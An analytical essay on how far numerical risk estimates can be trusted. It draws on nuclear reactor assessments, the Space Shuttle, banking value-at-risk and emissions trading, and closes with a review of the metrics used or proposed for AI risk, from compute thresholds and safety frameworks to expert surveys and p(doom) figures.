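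Three accidents are a small sample. If the estimate of 1 in 20,000 had been correct, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more. Siu and colleagues object that worldwide rates treat all reactors as interchangeable, although their designs differ and owners have improved them over time. The record suggests that the estimate was too low, but it can't show how wide the bounds should have been.

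### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman described the gap in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the January 1986 *Challenger* accident, which killed seven astronauts. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

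Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might get the failure rate of a mature solid-fuel rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

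Estimates for the Shuttle's main engines varied just as much:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 |

A reader who saw only one row might have taken its number for a measured property of the engine. Feynman's own estimate for the whole vehicle was "of the order of a percent", and he added that it was difficult to be more accurate.

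Hot gas had eroded the booster rockets' rubber seals, called O-rings, on earlier flights. To predict the damage, NASA used a formula in which erosion rose with heat to the power of 0.58. The exponent came from fitting a line to data on a similar material, and some data points were twice or half the fitted value. In a test, a ring failed only when cut three times as deep as the worst erosion so far, and NASA officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Any erosion meant the engineers didn't understand the joint, so they couldn't know the next flight would stay within the margin.

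Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, which would be gaming, or they may have believed it. The NASA paper *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that the agency stopped doing risk analysis during the Apollo programme because the estimates were disturbingly high and might worry the public. That makes a motive for gaming more plausible, but it doesn't show what the Shuttle's managers believed years later.

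NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. Their figure was badly biased as well as falsely precise. Its error bounds would have had to extend to a thousand times the figure itself to include the engineers' estimate.

A careful assessment would also have underestimated the Shuttle's risk, because analysts didn't yet appreciate the dangers that destroyed *Challenger* and later *Columbia*. Using a NASA reconstruction of the Shuttle's risk, Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before *Challenger* was about five times what a detailed assessment could have shown at the time. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk had barely fallen over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

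Benjamin and colleagues propose allowing for such gaps with a margin. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and analysts expect the true risk to be five times the calculated one, the calculated risk must be below 1 in 5,000. The right margin is hard to know. For other launch vehicles, the initial ratio of true to calculated risk ranged from about 1 for the American Delta, which built on an earlier rocket, to about 10 for a Soviet family developed in a hurry. But a regulator who allows no margin is also guessing, because that assumes a ratio of 1, which is probably wrong for a new technology.

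### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A margin based on past programmes needs past programmes. Ord and colleagues offer a more general argument for distrusting very small probabilities:

1. A risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the reasoning behind it is sound.
2. The reasoning may be flawed, through a bad theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic, and no calculation can fully allow for its own mistakes.
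3. If the reasoning is flawed, the catastrophe still has some probability, which the calculation doesn't supply.
4. The overall probability must therefore cover both cases.

With $s$ for the stated risk, $f$ for the chance of a flaw and $u$ for the risk if there is one, the overall risk is:

$$s\,(1 - f) + u f$$

Suppose a report states a risk of one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is flawed, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand:

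$$10^{-6} \times 0.99 + 10^{-3} \times 0.01 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

The overall risk is about 11 in a million, and about ten of those 11 come from the possibility of a flaw. Allowing for a flaw matters much less when the stated risk is large. If the report had stated a risk of 10%, a 1% chance of a flaw would leave the overall risk between 9.9% and 10.9%, no matter how high or low the risk would be if the report were flawed.

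A 1% chance of a flaw is a reasonable estimate for a published calculation. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. But many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying errors and may not have changed the conclusions.

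#### Are the last two figures just guesses?

A calculation might put a risk at 1 in a million but contain a flaw. If the chance of a flaw is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and the risk given a flaw is anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the overall risk is between about 1 and about 1,000 in a million. Reporting a single figure from that range as a finding, such as 11 in a million, would also be false precision.

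But the argument still requires whoever states the original figure to justify it. One in a million is a good overall estimate only if the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the risk given a flaw, is well below one in a million. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, the risk given a flaw must be well below 1 in 10,000. Someone who relies on the report should be able to explain why the risk given a flaw is that low, and a report written as if its reasoning were sound doesn't help them do that.

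A possible flaw in a risk estimate of one in a million can raise the expected risk even if the flaw is just as likely to mean that the true risk is lower, because the estimate has very little room to fall. Suppose half of the possible flaws would mean no danger at all and the other half a risk of 2 in 1,000. The average is 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the original estimate.

The history of particle accelerators partly supports the argument, because experts missed a real flaw in a safety case, but fixing it did not raise the estimated risk. In 1999 physicists calculated, in about 30 steps, that an American collider had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Observers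 will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. When they corrected for this, Tegmark and Bostrom got a lower limit on the risk, of less than one in a trillion.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the law and concludes that the upper limit on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. The actual risk could be lower than this limit, because a 1% chance of a flaw means a 1% chance of disaster only if every flaw would lead to one.

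Taken too far, the argument would rule out almost any action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil seems no more likely to end the world than not dropping it. They also accept that some very small probabilities are reliable, such as the odds in a lottery. And they apply the argument to their own paper. If a reader gives the paper only a 10% chance of being right, the probability in the example above still comes to $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 11$, or 2 in a million, twice what the report stated.

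A second, independent calculation helps a great deal. If each calculation has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the risk in the example drops from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. But calculations can share a fault, just as pumps can. If a tenth of the flaws affect both, the risk is about 2.1 in a million.

### How a single best estimate helps gaming

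Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 10 in 100,000 on core damage frequency and applies it to the owner's best estimate. The owner calculates 11, so the plant fails. The owner then makes a defensible change to one assumption and gets 9, so the plant passes. If the true value could be five times higher or lower than the estimate (a 90% range, assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the chance that the plant exceeds the limit has fallen only from 54% to 46%. The regulator has reversed its decision with almost no change in what it knows about the plant's risk.

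The recalculation at the Watts Bar plant lowered its risk estimate by a factor of about four. That is less than the factor of 5 margin of error that Lewis and colleagues considered too small for the Reactor Safety Study. If the Watts Bar estimates were about as uncertain, the plant went from missing the safety goal to meeting it through a change within the range of error. An owner in that position can look through the defensible answers for one that passes, without falsifying anything. A regulator who sees a single number can't tell how many the owner tried.

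Even the meaning of "best estimate" is partly a matter of choice. The Reactor Safety Study reported medians, which some readers mistook for averages. With an uncertainty of a factor of 5, the average is about 1.6 times the median, because the high values pull it up. A plant with a median of 7 in 100,000 would therefore meet the limit of 10 in 100,000 if judged by its median, but not if judged by its average of about 11.

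The regulator could apply the limit to the top of the range instead. If the owner's best estimate were uncertain by a factor of 5, it would have to be 2 in 100,000 or lower. But an owner who claimed the uncertainty was a factor of 2 could pass with a best estimate of 5 in 100,000. Owners could game the limit by claiming false precision, so the regulator would have to set a minimum width for the range or check how the owner had calculated it.

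Another approach is to give the number less influence, as the NRC does by also considering a plant's layers of protection. Its guidance on licence changes cites unforeseen failures as a reason not to judge those layers by risk-assessment results alone. This approach limits what a plant's owner can gain from a favourable estimate, but it leaves more to the judgement of NRC staff.

### Would words be better?

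Even when a risk estimate is very uncertain, calling the risk "low" or "high" can hide more than giving a number with wide bounds. NASA's managers and engineers could all have agreed that the risk of losing a Shuttle was low without noticing that their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. Regulators can also test "1 in 20,000 per reactor-year" against accident records, but "very low" is too vague to test this way.

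Someone has to decide whether to launch the Shuttle or license the reactor, even if nobody estimates the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the *Challenger* decision with the one facing AI developers, argues that decision-makers often have to rely on imprecise and disputed probabilities based on experts' judgement. Lewis and colleagues likewise thought that a calculation could be useful even if it gave only bounds, provided that the analysts said so. But the range for the three control rods, from one in a trillion to one in a million, was too wide to inform a decision.

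Error bounds get lost when people repeat a number. The Executive Summary was by far the most widely read part of the Reactor Safety Study, and the reviewers found that it didn't emphasise the uncertainties enough. In 1979 the NRC told its staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the study, and to give out new copies of the study only with the review attached.

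## How long a wrong number can survive, and when it is still useful

The rarer a harm is, the longer a wrong estimate of its frequency can last. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, notes that this happened twice in 52,000 hours, and the whole fleet had to stop flying for inspection. If Boeing had been right, the chance of even one such event in that many hours would have been about 1 in 200.

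### Trading losses

Bank supervisors get new evidence every trading day, but a moderately wrong value-at-risk (VaR) can still pass for a year or more. If a bank's losses exceed its VaR on 2% of days instead of 1%, it will average five such days, called exceptions, in every 250. Five is enough to leave the green zone, but about 44% of the time the bank will have four or fewer. The one-year chances below come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The three-year chances assume independent years, and the second column assumes a bell curve.

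| Days with losses above VaR | VaR too low by | Chance of a green year | Chance of three green years running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| 2% | 12% | 44% | 8% |
| 3% | 19% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 4% | 25% | 3% | Almost none |

A stricter cut-off would catch more bad models but also flag more good ones. If supervisors acted at the third exception instead of the fifth, they would miss the 2% bank only 12% of the time, but they would wrongly suspect 46% of banks with accurate models each year. The Committee concluded that no single cut-off keeps both errors low, so it uses zones.

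Three years of backtesting would catch most of these banks, unless they change their models in the meantime.

Banks could also hide exceptions by including fees in their trading results, because steady fee income offsets losses. The Committee therefore makes banks use the higher of two exception counts, one based on their actual results and the other on the results they would have had with their end-of-day positions unchanged.

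### Carbon credits and reactors

Only a comparison-group study can expose a bad carbon credit, often years after a buyer has used it.

Reactor accidents reveal errors in risk estimates without a special study, but very slowly. Suppose the world has 400 reactors and their owners claim a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 100,000 per year for each. At that rate, there would be one accident every 250 years on average. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there would be one every 25 years. But even at the higher rate, there is a 37% chance of no accident in 25 years. It would take about 75 accident-free years to rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence, and by then many of the reactors would have closed.

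A single country has even less data. When Raju wrote, India had run its reactors for 394 reactor-years without a major accident, and in 2011 its prime minister called the safety record "impeccable". If the true rate were one core damage accident per 1,000 reactor-years, a hundred times India's guideline for new plants, the chance of such a record would still be about 67%.

### Predictions against the accident record

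Raju compared the worldwide record of fuel melting with the rates manufacturers claimed for new designs. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and Raju counted eight cases in which a significant amount of fuel had melted: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three units at Fukushima, two less well-known cases at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. That is about one per 1,900 reactor-years. The manufacturers claimed 7.08 per 10 million reactor-years for the French EPR and 5.09 per 10 million for the American AP1000. Both claims have three significant figures, which is remarkably precise for such rare events.

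Raju then calculated how likely it was, given the accidents, that the true rate was as low as the claimed one. The calculation treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand and assumes that accidents are independent. With $n$ accidents in $T$ reactor-years and a very low claimed rate $\lambda_0$, the answer is approximately:

$$P(\lambda \le \lambda_0) \approx \frac{(\lambda_0 T)^{n+1}}{(n+1)!}$$

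For the EPR, $\lambda_0 T$ is about 0.011, so the claimed rate implies about one accident in a hundred such histories. With eight accidents, the probability that the claim is right is about $5 \times 10^{-24}$. Counting Fukushima as one accident raises that probability to $3 \times 10^{-18}$.

These probabilities are far smaller than the chance that Raju's model is wrong, so by Ord and colleagues' argument they can't be taken at face value. Raju also warns against using them as precise bounds, and claims only that the probability stays tiny under any reasonable assumptions.

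That is harder to establish for new designs than for old ones. No EPR or AP1000 was operating by 2012, so all eight accidents happened at other types of reactor. Raju's second model allows for safety to improve with experience, but by a factor of 50 at most. The rate in the accident record is about 740 times the rate claimed for the EPR, so this limit almost excludes the claim before any data are considered. The accident record alone can't rule out a 740-fold improvement, though such an improvement may well be implausible.

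The record is much stronger evidence about the reactors that produced it. If their core damage rate had averaged 1 in 100,000, the chance of no core damage at all would have been 86%.

Raju also argues that reactor suppliers don't believe their own figures. Indian law could make them liable for up to about 25 billion rupees after an accident caused by substandard equipment. Officials claimed an accident rate of 1 in 10 million per reactor per year for the Kudankulam plant. At that rate, insuring a reactor for the full liability should cost about 2,500 rupees a year, yet suppliers resisted it. Similarly, German banks charged higher interest on loans they had reported as safe. A supplier might also fear that a future government would ignore the liability cap, but even \$200 billion of damage would imply a premium of only \$20,000 a year at the claimed rate. The suppliers' resistance is some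 evidence that they doubt the figures, though firms may refuse a ruinous liability even if they think it very unlikely.

#### Can regulators pool different reactors?

The American regulator's staff replied to such comparisons in the report by Siu and colleagues, a project George Apostolakis started as a commissioner in 2013. The staff's main objection is that pooling treats all reactors, past and present, as identical. The results also depend on what each researcher counts. Estimates published after Fukushima ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year. The highest estimate came from counting only boiling water reactors with certain types of containment and treating the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent events.

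American reactors alone had one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues calculate that this record is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1 to 80 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. The owners' calculations average about 5 per 100,000, which is within that range, so the record neither refutes nor confirms them.

The objection to pooling is partly right, but it could protect a wrong figure indefinitely. Owners modify their plants after every major accident, so they could always say that the accident happened to a kind of plant that no longer exists. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, answer that insurers' customers also learn from losses, yet insurers still find stable patterns in pooled records.

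Their own pooled record covers 174 nuclear accidents and measures each by its cost. Accidents costing more than \$20 million became less frequent after the 1970s, then levelled off at two or three a year per 1,000 plants. But Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the total damage. A regulator who only counted accidents would have seen an improvement and missed how much of the damage came from a few very large ones.

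Siu and colleagues concede that analysts should re-examine their methods if the accident record differs greatly from their calculations. That seems a reasonable use of pooled data, even if the data are too coarse to estimate the risk at a single plant.

### Learning from near-accidents

Regulators can test parts of a reactor risk calculation without waiting for an accident. Pumps and valves fail often enough that their failure rates in service can be compared with those in the assessments, and Siu and colleagues report that the two have generally agreed.

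Near-accidents test more of the calculation. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, take each event that could have led to core damage and estimate the chance, $p_i$, that it would have done so. They add these chances together and divide by the reactor-years of operation:

$$\mathrm{CDF} \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i$$

If 1,000 reactor-years produce ten events that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core, the estimate is 1 in 100,000.

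By this method, the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. Since 1980 it has averaged about 6 in 100,000, which supports the lower figures in recent assessments. This support comes from a method that critics of the industry could also use.

But an estimate based on near-accidents can omit the same hazards that the assessments omit. For Japan, South Korea and India together, the estimate is about 1.4 in 10,000 without the events of the 2011 tsunami, and nearly ten times higher with them. The $p_i$ also come from risk models or, outside the United States, from a rough conversion of each event's official severity rating. The American regulator's models failed to capture 30% of the significant near-accidents that occurred between 2000 and 2010.

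### Is a gamed number worse than none?

If a wrong figure can last for decades, a regulator might do better without one. Nassim Taleb, an options trader turned writer, made this case against VaR in *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997). He called the version then in use "potentially dangerous malpractice" and wanted banks to suspend it. His argument assumes that the number misleads people, displaces their judgement and gives them a justification for taking more risk.

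#### Does it mislead?

Taleb argued that the error in estimating rare losses could be larger than the risk itself. Philippe Jorion, who wrote a textbook on VaR, defended tools like VaR as useful if banks adapt them to the purpose. But he agreed that recent data can't measure infrequent risks (Jorion 2001).

A biased number can still be useful to someone who knows the size of the bias. If every bank understates its risk by 20%, the supervisor can multiply every report by 1.25. A single correction doesn't work if some banks understate their risk more than others. Suppose one bank has a risk of 10 and reports 10, while another has a risk of 12 and reports 9. A supervisor who trusts these figures will watch the safer bank more closely, which is worse than having no figures and watching both equally. The evidence that banks short of capital understated their risk more suggests that gaming can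 reverse the ranking of banks, but not that it generally does.

#### Does it displace judgement?

Taleb predicted that bankers would use VaR as an alibi, a record of diligence to show shareholders and taxpayers after a disaster. A familiar version of the argument compares VaR to a faulty altimeter. A pilot who trusts it may crash, but would look out of the window without one. Zumbach (2009), in *VaR as an Altimeter*, replied that pilots keep altimeters that are often wrong by 100 metres because they also look out of the window. Zumbach worked for RiskMetrics, which sold VaR systems, but the reply is fair for a bank that can check its VaR against daily losses. It's less reassuring for a reactor, because nobody can observe how close a rare accident is.

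People can also ignore a warning from one measure without using another to justify it, as a senior risk manager at JPMorgan did before the London Whale losses.

The Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio is a harder case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the plant delay a shutdown meant to check for cracked tubing. In March 2002 the plant found that leaks had extensively corroded the head of the reactor vessel, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. GAO found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, yet still above the level the NRC generally accepted. The NRC (2004) said this last point was "not factually correct". If GAO was right, officials overrode a number that should have made them more cautious; otherwise, a number that was too low helped to justify a dangerous delay.

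#### Does it license more risk?

Taleb (2009) told a committee of the House of Representatives that VaR increases risk-taking even among people who know it is unreliable. He attributed this to anchoring, in which people's decisions shift towards a number they have seen even when they know it is uninformative. That is plausible, but general evidence of anchoring doesn't show how much extra risk banks took because of VaR.

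Understating VaR also lets traders take larger positions. If a trading desk has a VaR limit of \$10 million and its model understates VaR by half, the traders can double their positions without exceeding the limit. JPMorgan's replacement model created room for more trading in this way.

The desk might take less risk without VaR, depending on what replaces the limit. Taleb pointed out that anyone could calculate leverage with an abacus, and that leverage would have exposed some of the excesses that VaR's defenders said VaR would catch. But a limit on leverage alone lets a bank buy riskier assets, and banks have shrunk their balance sheets for a few days at the end of a quarter to meet one. Taleb also preferred a list of crisis scenarios with the loss in each and no probabilities. Jorion saw no difference between this and stress testing, which banks have gamed by buying contracts that pay out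 in the regulator's hypothetical recession.

So abolishing VaR would not end gaming. Keeping VaR and adding a second, cruder limit would restrict how much extra risk a falsely low VaR could allow. The third premise is strongest where the gamed number is the only limit.

### What the calculations uncovered

Reactor assessments have found dangers that engineers had underrated. Before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, designers concentrated on a break in the largest cooling pipe. The study showed that smaller breaks, human error and equipment not classed as safety equipment could matter more. At Three Mile Island four years later, the reactor lost coolant through a relief valve that had stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening.

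Later assessments drew attention to station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. In 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to withstand a blackout for a specified time. Siu and colleagues say that assessment findings prompted the rule, so here calculation led to protection before a blackout had damaged the core of an American reactor.

In *Building Trust in Nuclear Power Stations Needs Knowledge Sharing Process* (Japan SPOTLIGHT, 2022), Apostolakis explains that an assessment may generate thousands of accident sequences, but usually only about 15 matter for public health, so engineers can work on those. Apostolakis, who by then directed a research centre for Japan's electricity industry, also credits the assessments with much of the fall in American CDF since 1970.

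That claim is partly circular, because the assessments produce the CDF figures. The near-accident data also show a large fall, but Wheatley and colleagues attribute it to changes that regulators and owners made after Three Mile Island. Some of those changes drew on risk assessments and others on the accident itself, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from calculation. The specific discoveries are better evidence of the value of risk assessment than the trend is.

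A risk assessment helps only if people take it seriously. Apostolakis says that people in Japan largely didn't before Fukushima, and that almost nobody peer-reviewed the results. International experts later reviewed the assessments for two Japanese plants and made many substantial comments, and the plants' owners revised the assessments.

### Measuring at the chimney

The American sulphur dioxide trading programme avoided much of the gaming problem by measuring the pollution directly. Congress created it in 1990 to reduce acid rain. From 1995, the power plants it covered needed one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and they could buy and sell allowances.

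Coal-fired plants had to install instruments in their chimneys that took readings at least every 15 minutes. If an instrument was out of service for long or too often, the rules filled the gap with a deliberately high figure, so a plant had little to gain from switching it off when emissions were high. For each ton a plant emitted beyond its allowances, it paid a fixed fine and lost one allowance from the next year's supply.

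Software like Volkswagen's would have had no separate emissions test to recognise, and plants did not have to estimate what they would have emitted under different circumstances. The owners still ran the instruments, so the rules also required regular accuracy tests. Owners could still cheat, but they would have had to tamper with equipment or records rather than just choose a convenient assumption.

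Direct measurement works for a gas that leaves through a chimney, but not for the chance of a core melt. Even for sulphur dioxide, it gives the tons emitted rather than the harm, which depends on who lives downwind.

### Finding weaknesses, ranking options and proving a limit

People use a risk metric to find weaknesses, to choose between options, and to show that an activity's risk is below a limit. Suppose a reactor's true risk per 100,000 reactor-years is 6 from pipe breaks, 3 from fires and 1 from pump failures. The total is 10 and the limit is 6. If the owner's method halves every figure, the reported total is 5 and the plant wrongly passes. But pipe breaks still appear as the biggest weakness, and halving their risk still looks better than halving the risk of fires.

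Proving that a risk is below a limit requires the total to be right, including hazards nobody has listed, whereas the other two uses can still work despite an error that affects everything equally. Wheatley and colleagues likewise think nuclear assessments are mainly useful for comparing designs and plans, and less so for their absolute figures. A limit also creates the strongest motive for gaming, because a small change in the number can reverse the decision.

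That gaming can then spoil the other uses. Suppose the owner instead works only on the largest item and finds assumptions that lower the estimate for pipe breaks from 6 to 1. The total is again 5, but fires now look like the biggest weakness. Halving the fire risk would remove 1.5 units, while halving the pipe-break risk appears to remove only 0.5 but would really remove 3. The owner may spend the safety budget on fires and believe the calculation supports it.

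A regulator could try to protect the useful part by letting owners keep a separate, frank assessment that carries no penalties. It would need other evidence to enforce the limit, such as physical inspections and required backup systems. The arrangement would be hardest to maintain when the frank assessment revealed a serious problem, because the regulator could hardly ignore it. Owners who expected the regulator to act would have a reason not to look for such problems.

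## Numbers proposed or used for AI risk

At the end of 2026, there is no single accepted number for the risk of an AI model, as there is with value-at-risk for banks and core damage frequency for reactors. AI developers and regulators use several numbers, each of which addresses part of the risk. The numbers that have consequences mostly measure how a developer trained a model or what the model can do, and no decisions yet depend on the numbers that estimate harm.

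| Number | What it measures | Who calculates it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic used to train a model | The developer | Legal duties in the EU and California |
| Capability threshold | Whether a model can do something dangerous | Mostly the developer | Safeguards under the developer's own policy |
| Capability index | General ability across many tests | Research groups | Nothing formal |
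| Expert probability | Opinions about future harm | Survey teams and individuals | Nothing formal |
| Quantitative risk model | Expected yearly damage in one scenario | Researchers | Nothing formal |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its "systemic risk" class if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class, and the Commission can add models trained with less compute.

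California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers of models above that threshold with more than \$500 million in annual revenue.

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model as six times its parameters (its adjustable values) times the tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the EU line. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and is over. The second model may be slightly better, but there is no particular change in its ability to cause harm at the line.

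Compute is less directly related to harm than any other number in the table. Better training methods also get more ability out of the same compute, so models at a fixed threshold become more capable each year. However, a developer can calculate compute before training begins, without any theory of what might go wrong. Both laws use it only to decide which developers must meet additional requirements, which seems a reasonable use of a crude measure.

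### Capability thresholds

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. The developer promises to apply certain safeguards if tests show that a model can do a specific dangerous thing. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, concerned AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by producing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

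Most thresholds are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, and many used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining how much uplift counts as meaningful. None set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

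No company stated how much risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. Some gave only the severity. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over \$1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Without a probability, xAI's wording could be adopted both by a developer that accepts a 1% yearly chance of 100 deaths and by one that accepts a one-in-a-million chance. On average, the first accepts one death a year and the second accepts one every 10,000 years.

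Aviation regulators do state the probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also had clauses about marginal risk. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, the company could relax its own safeguards, because its model would add little to the danger. A threshold with such a clause depends, like a carbon credit, on an estimate of what would happen anyway.

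Stelling and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also develops quantitative risk models, so their criteria unsurprisingly reward numbers. They scored companies' written commitments rather than their actions, and Anthropic has since replaced the framework they assessed. But no published framework stated a probability in late 2025, which anyone can check by reading them.

### What the law requires developers to estimate

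A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. They can give these estimates in numbers, in words such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or in a mixture of the two. Signatories must also define tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do, and decide which tiers are acceptable.

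A company can therefore meet the requirement without calculating anything, and two companies that both write "unlikely" could mean very different chances.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage. The law sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for "material". Large developers must publish a framework that explains the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk, and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. None of these documents has to include a numerical probability.

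According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to \$1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. Violations of a precise framework are easier to identify than violations of a vague one, so the penalty may discourage companies from putting numbers in their frameworks.

### Capability indices

A capability index combines many tests into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Models take different sets of tests, and some tests are much harder than others, so a simple average would be misleading. Epoch instead fits a statistical model in which each AI model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, and each test $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability:

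$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points more able should score 73%, and a model 20 points more able should score 88%. The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known test scores. Epoch fixes the scale by assigning values to two reference models, so an ability score has meaning only in comparison with other values on the scale.

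The index measures ability, not risk. A model can gain points by getting better at algebra without becoming more useful to a criminal, and two models with the same score can have very different safeguards. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 uses the index.

### Asking experts

Some AI risk figures come from surveys that ask people how likely a catastrophe is. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, inequality and loss of privacy. If companies and governments add no new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the average estimate stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

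"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than \$100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A 10% chance of catastrophe from inequality is therefore not the same as a 10% chance of a million deaths. The averages could also hide a lot of disagreement. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10%.

The answers also do not give a total risk. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or 85%. If they always happened together, that chance would be 10%.

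MIT argues that a 10% chance over five years would be intolerable under most established ways of governing risk. For the deadlier risks, this would probably be true even if the experts had overestimated the chance by a factor of ten. A 1% chance over five years is about 0.2% a year, which is 20 times the highest core damage frequency that the American nuclear regulator's staff reported for existing reactors, and an accident that damages a core doesn't necessarily kill anyone.

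#### Personal estimates of doom

People in the field also quote their own "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They may not all be estimating the same event, because some people mean human extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

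Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public takes a figure from someone in his position as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, also treats p(doom) as a made-up number.

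The objection is weaker against "more than 10%", which is a loose bound that Hubinger presented as a personal belief. A figure of 99.99% is harder to defend because Ord and colleagues' point about flawed reasoning also applies to it. If there is a 1% chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and the probability of doom would be 50% in that case, the overall probability can't be above 99.5%.

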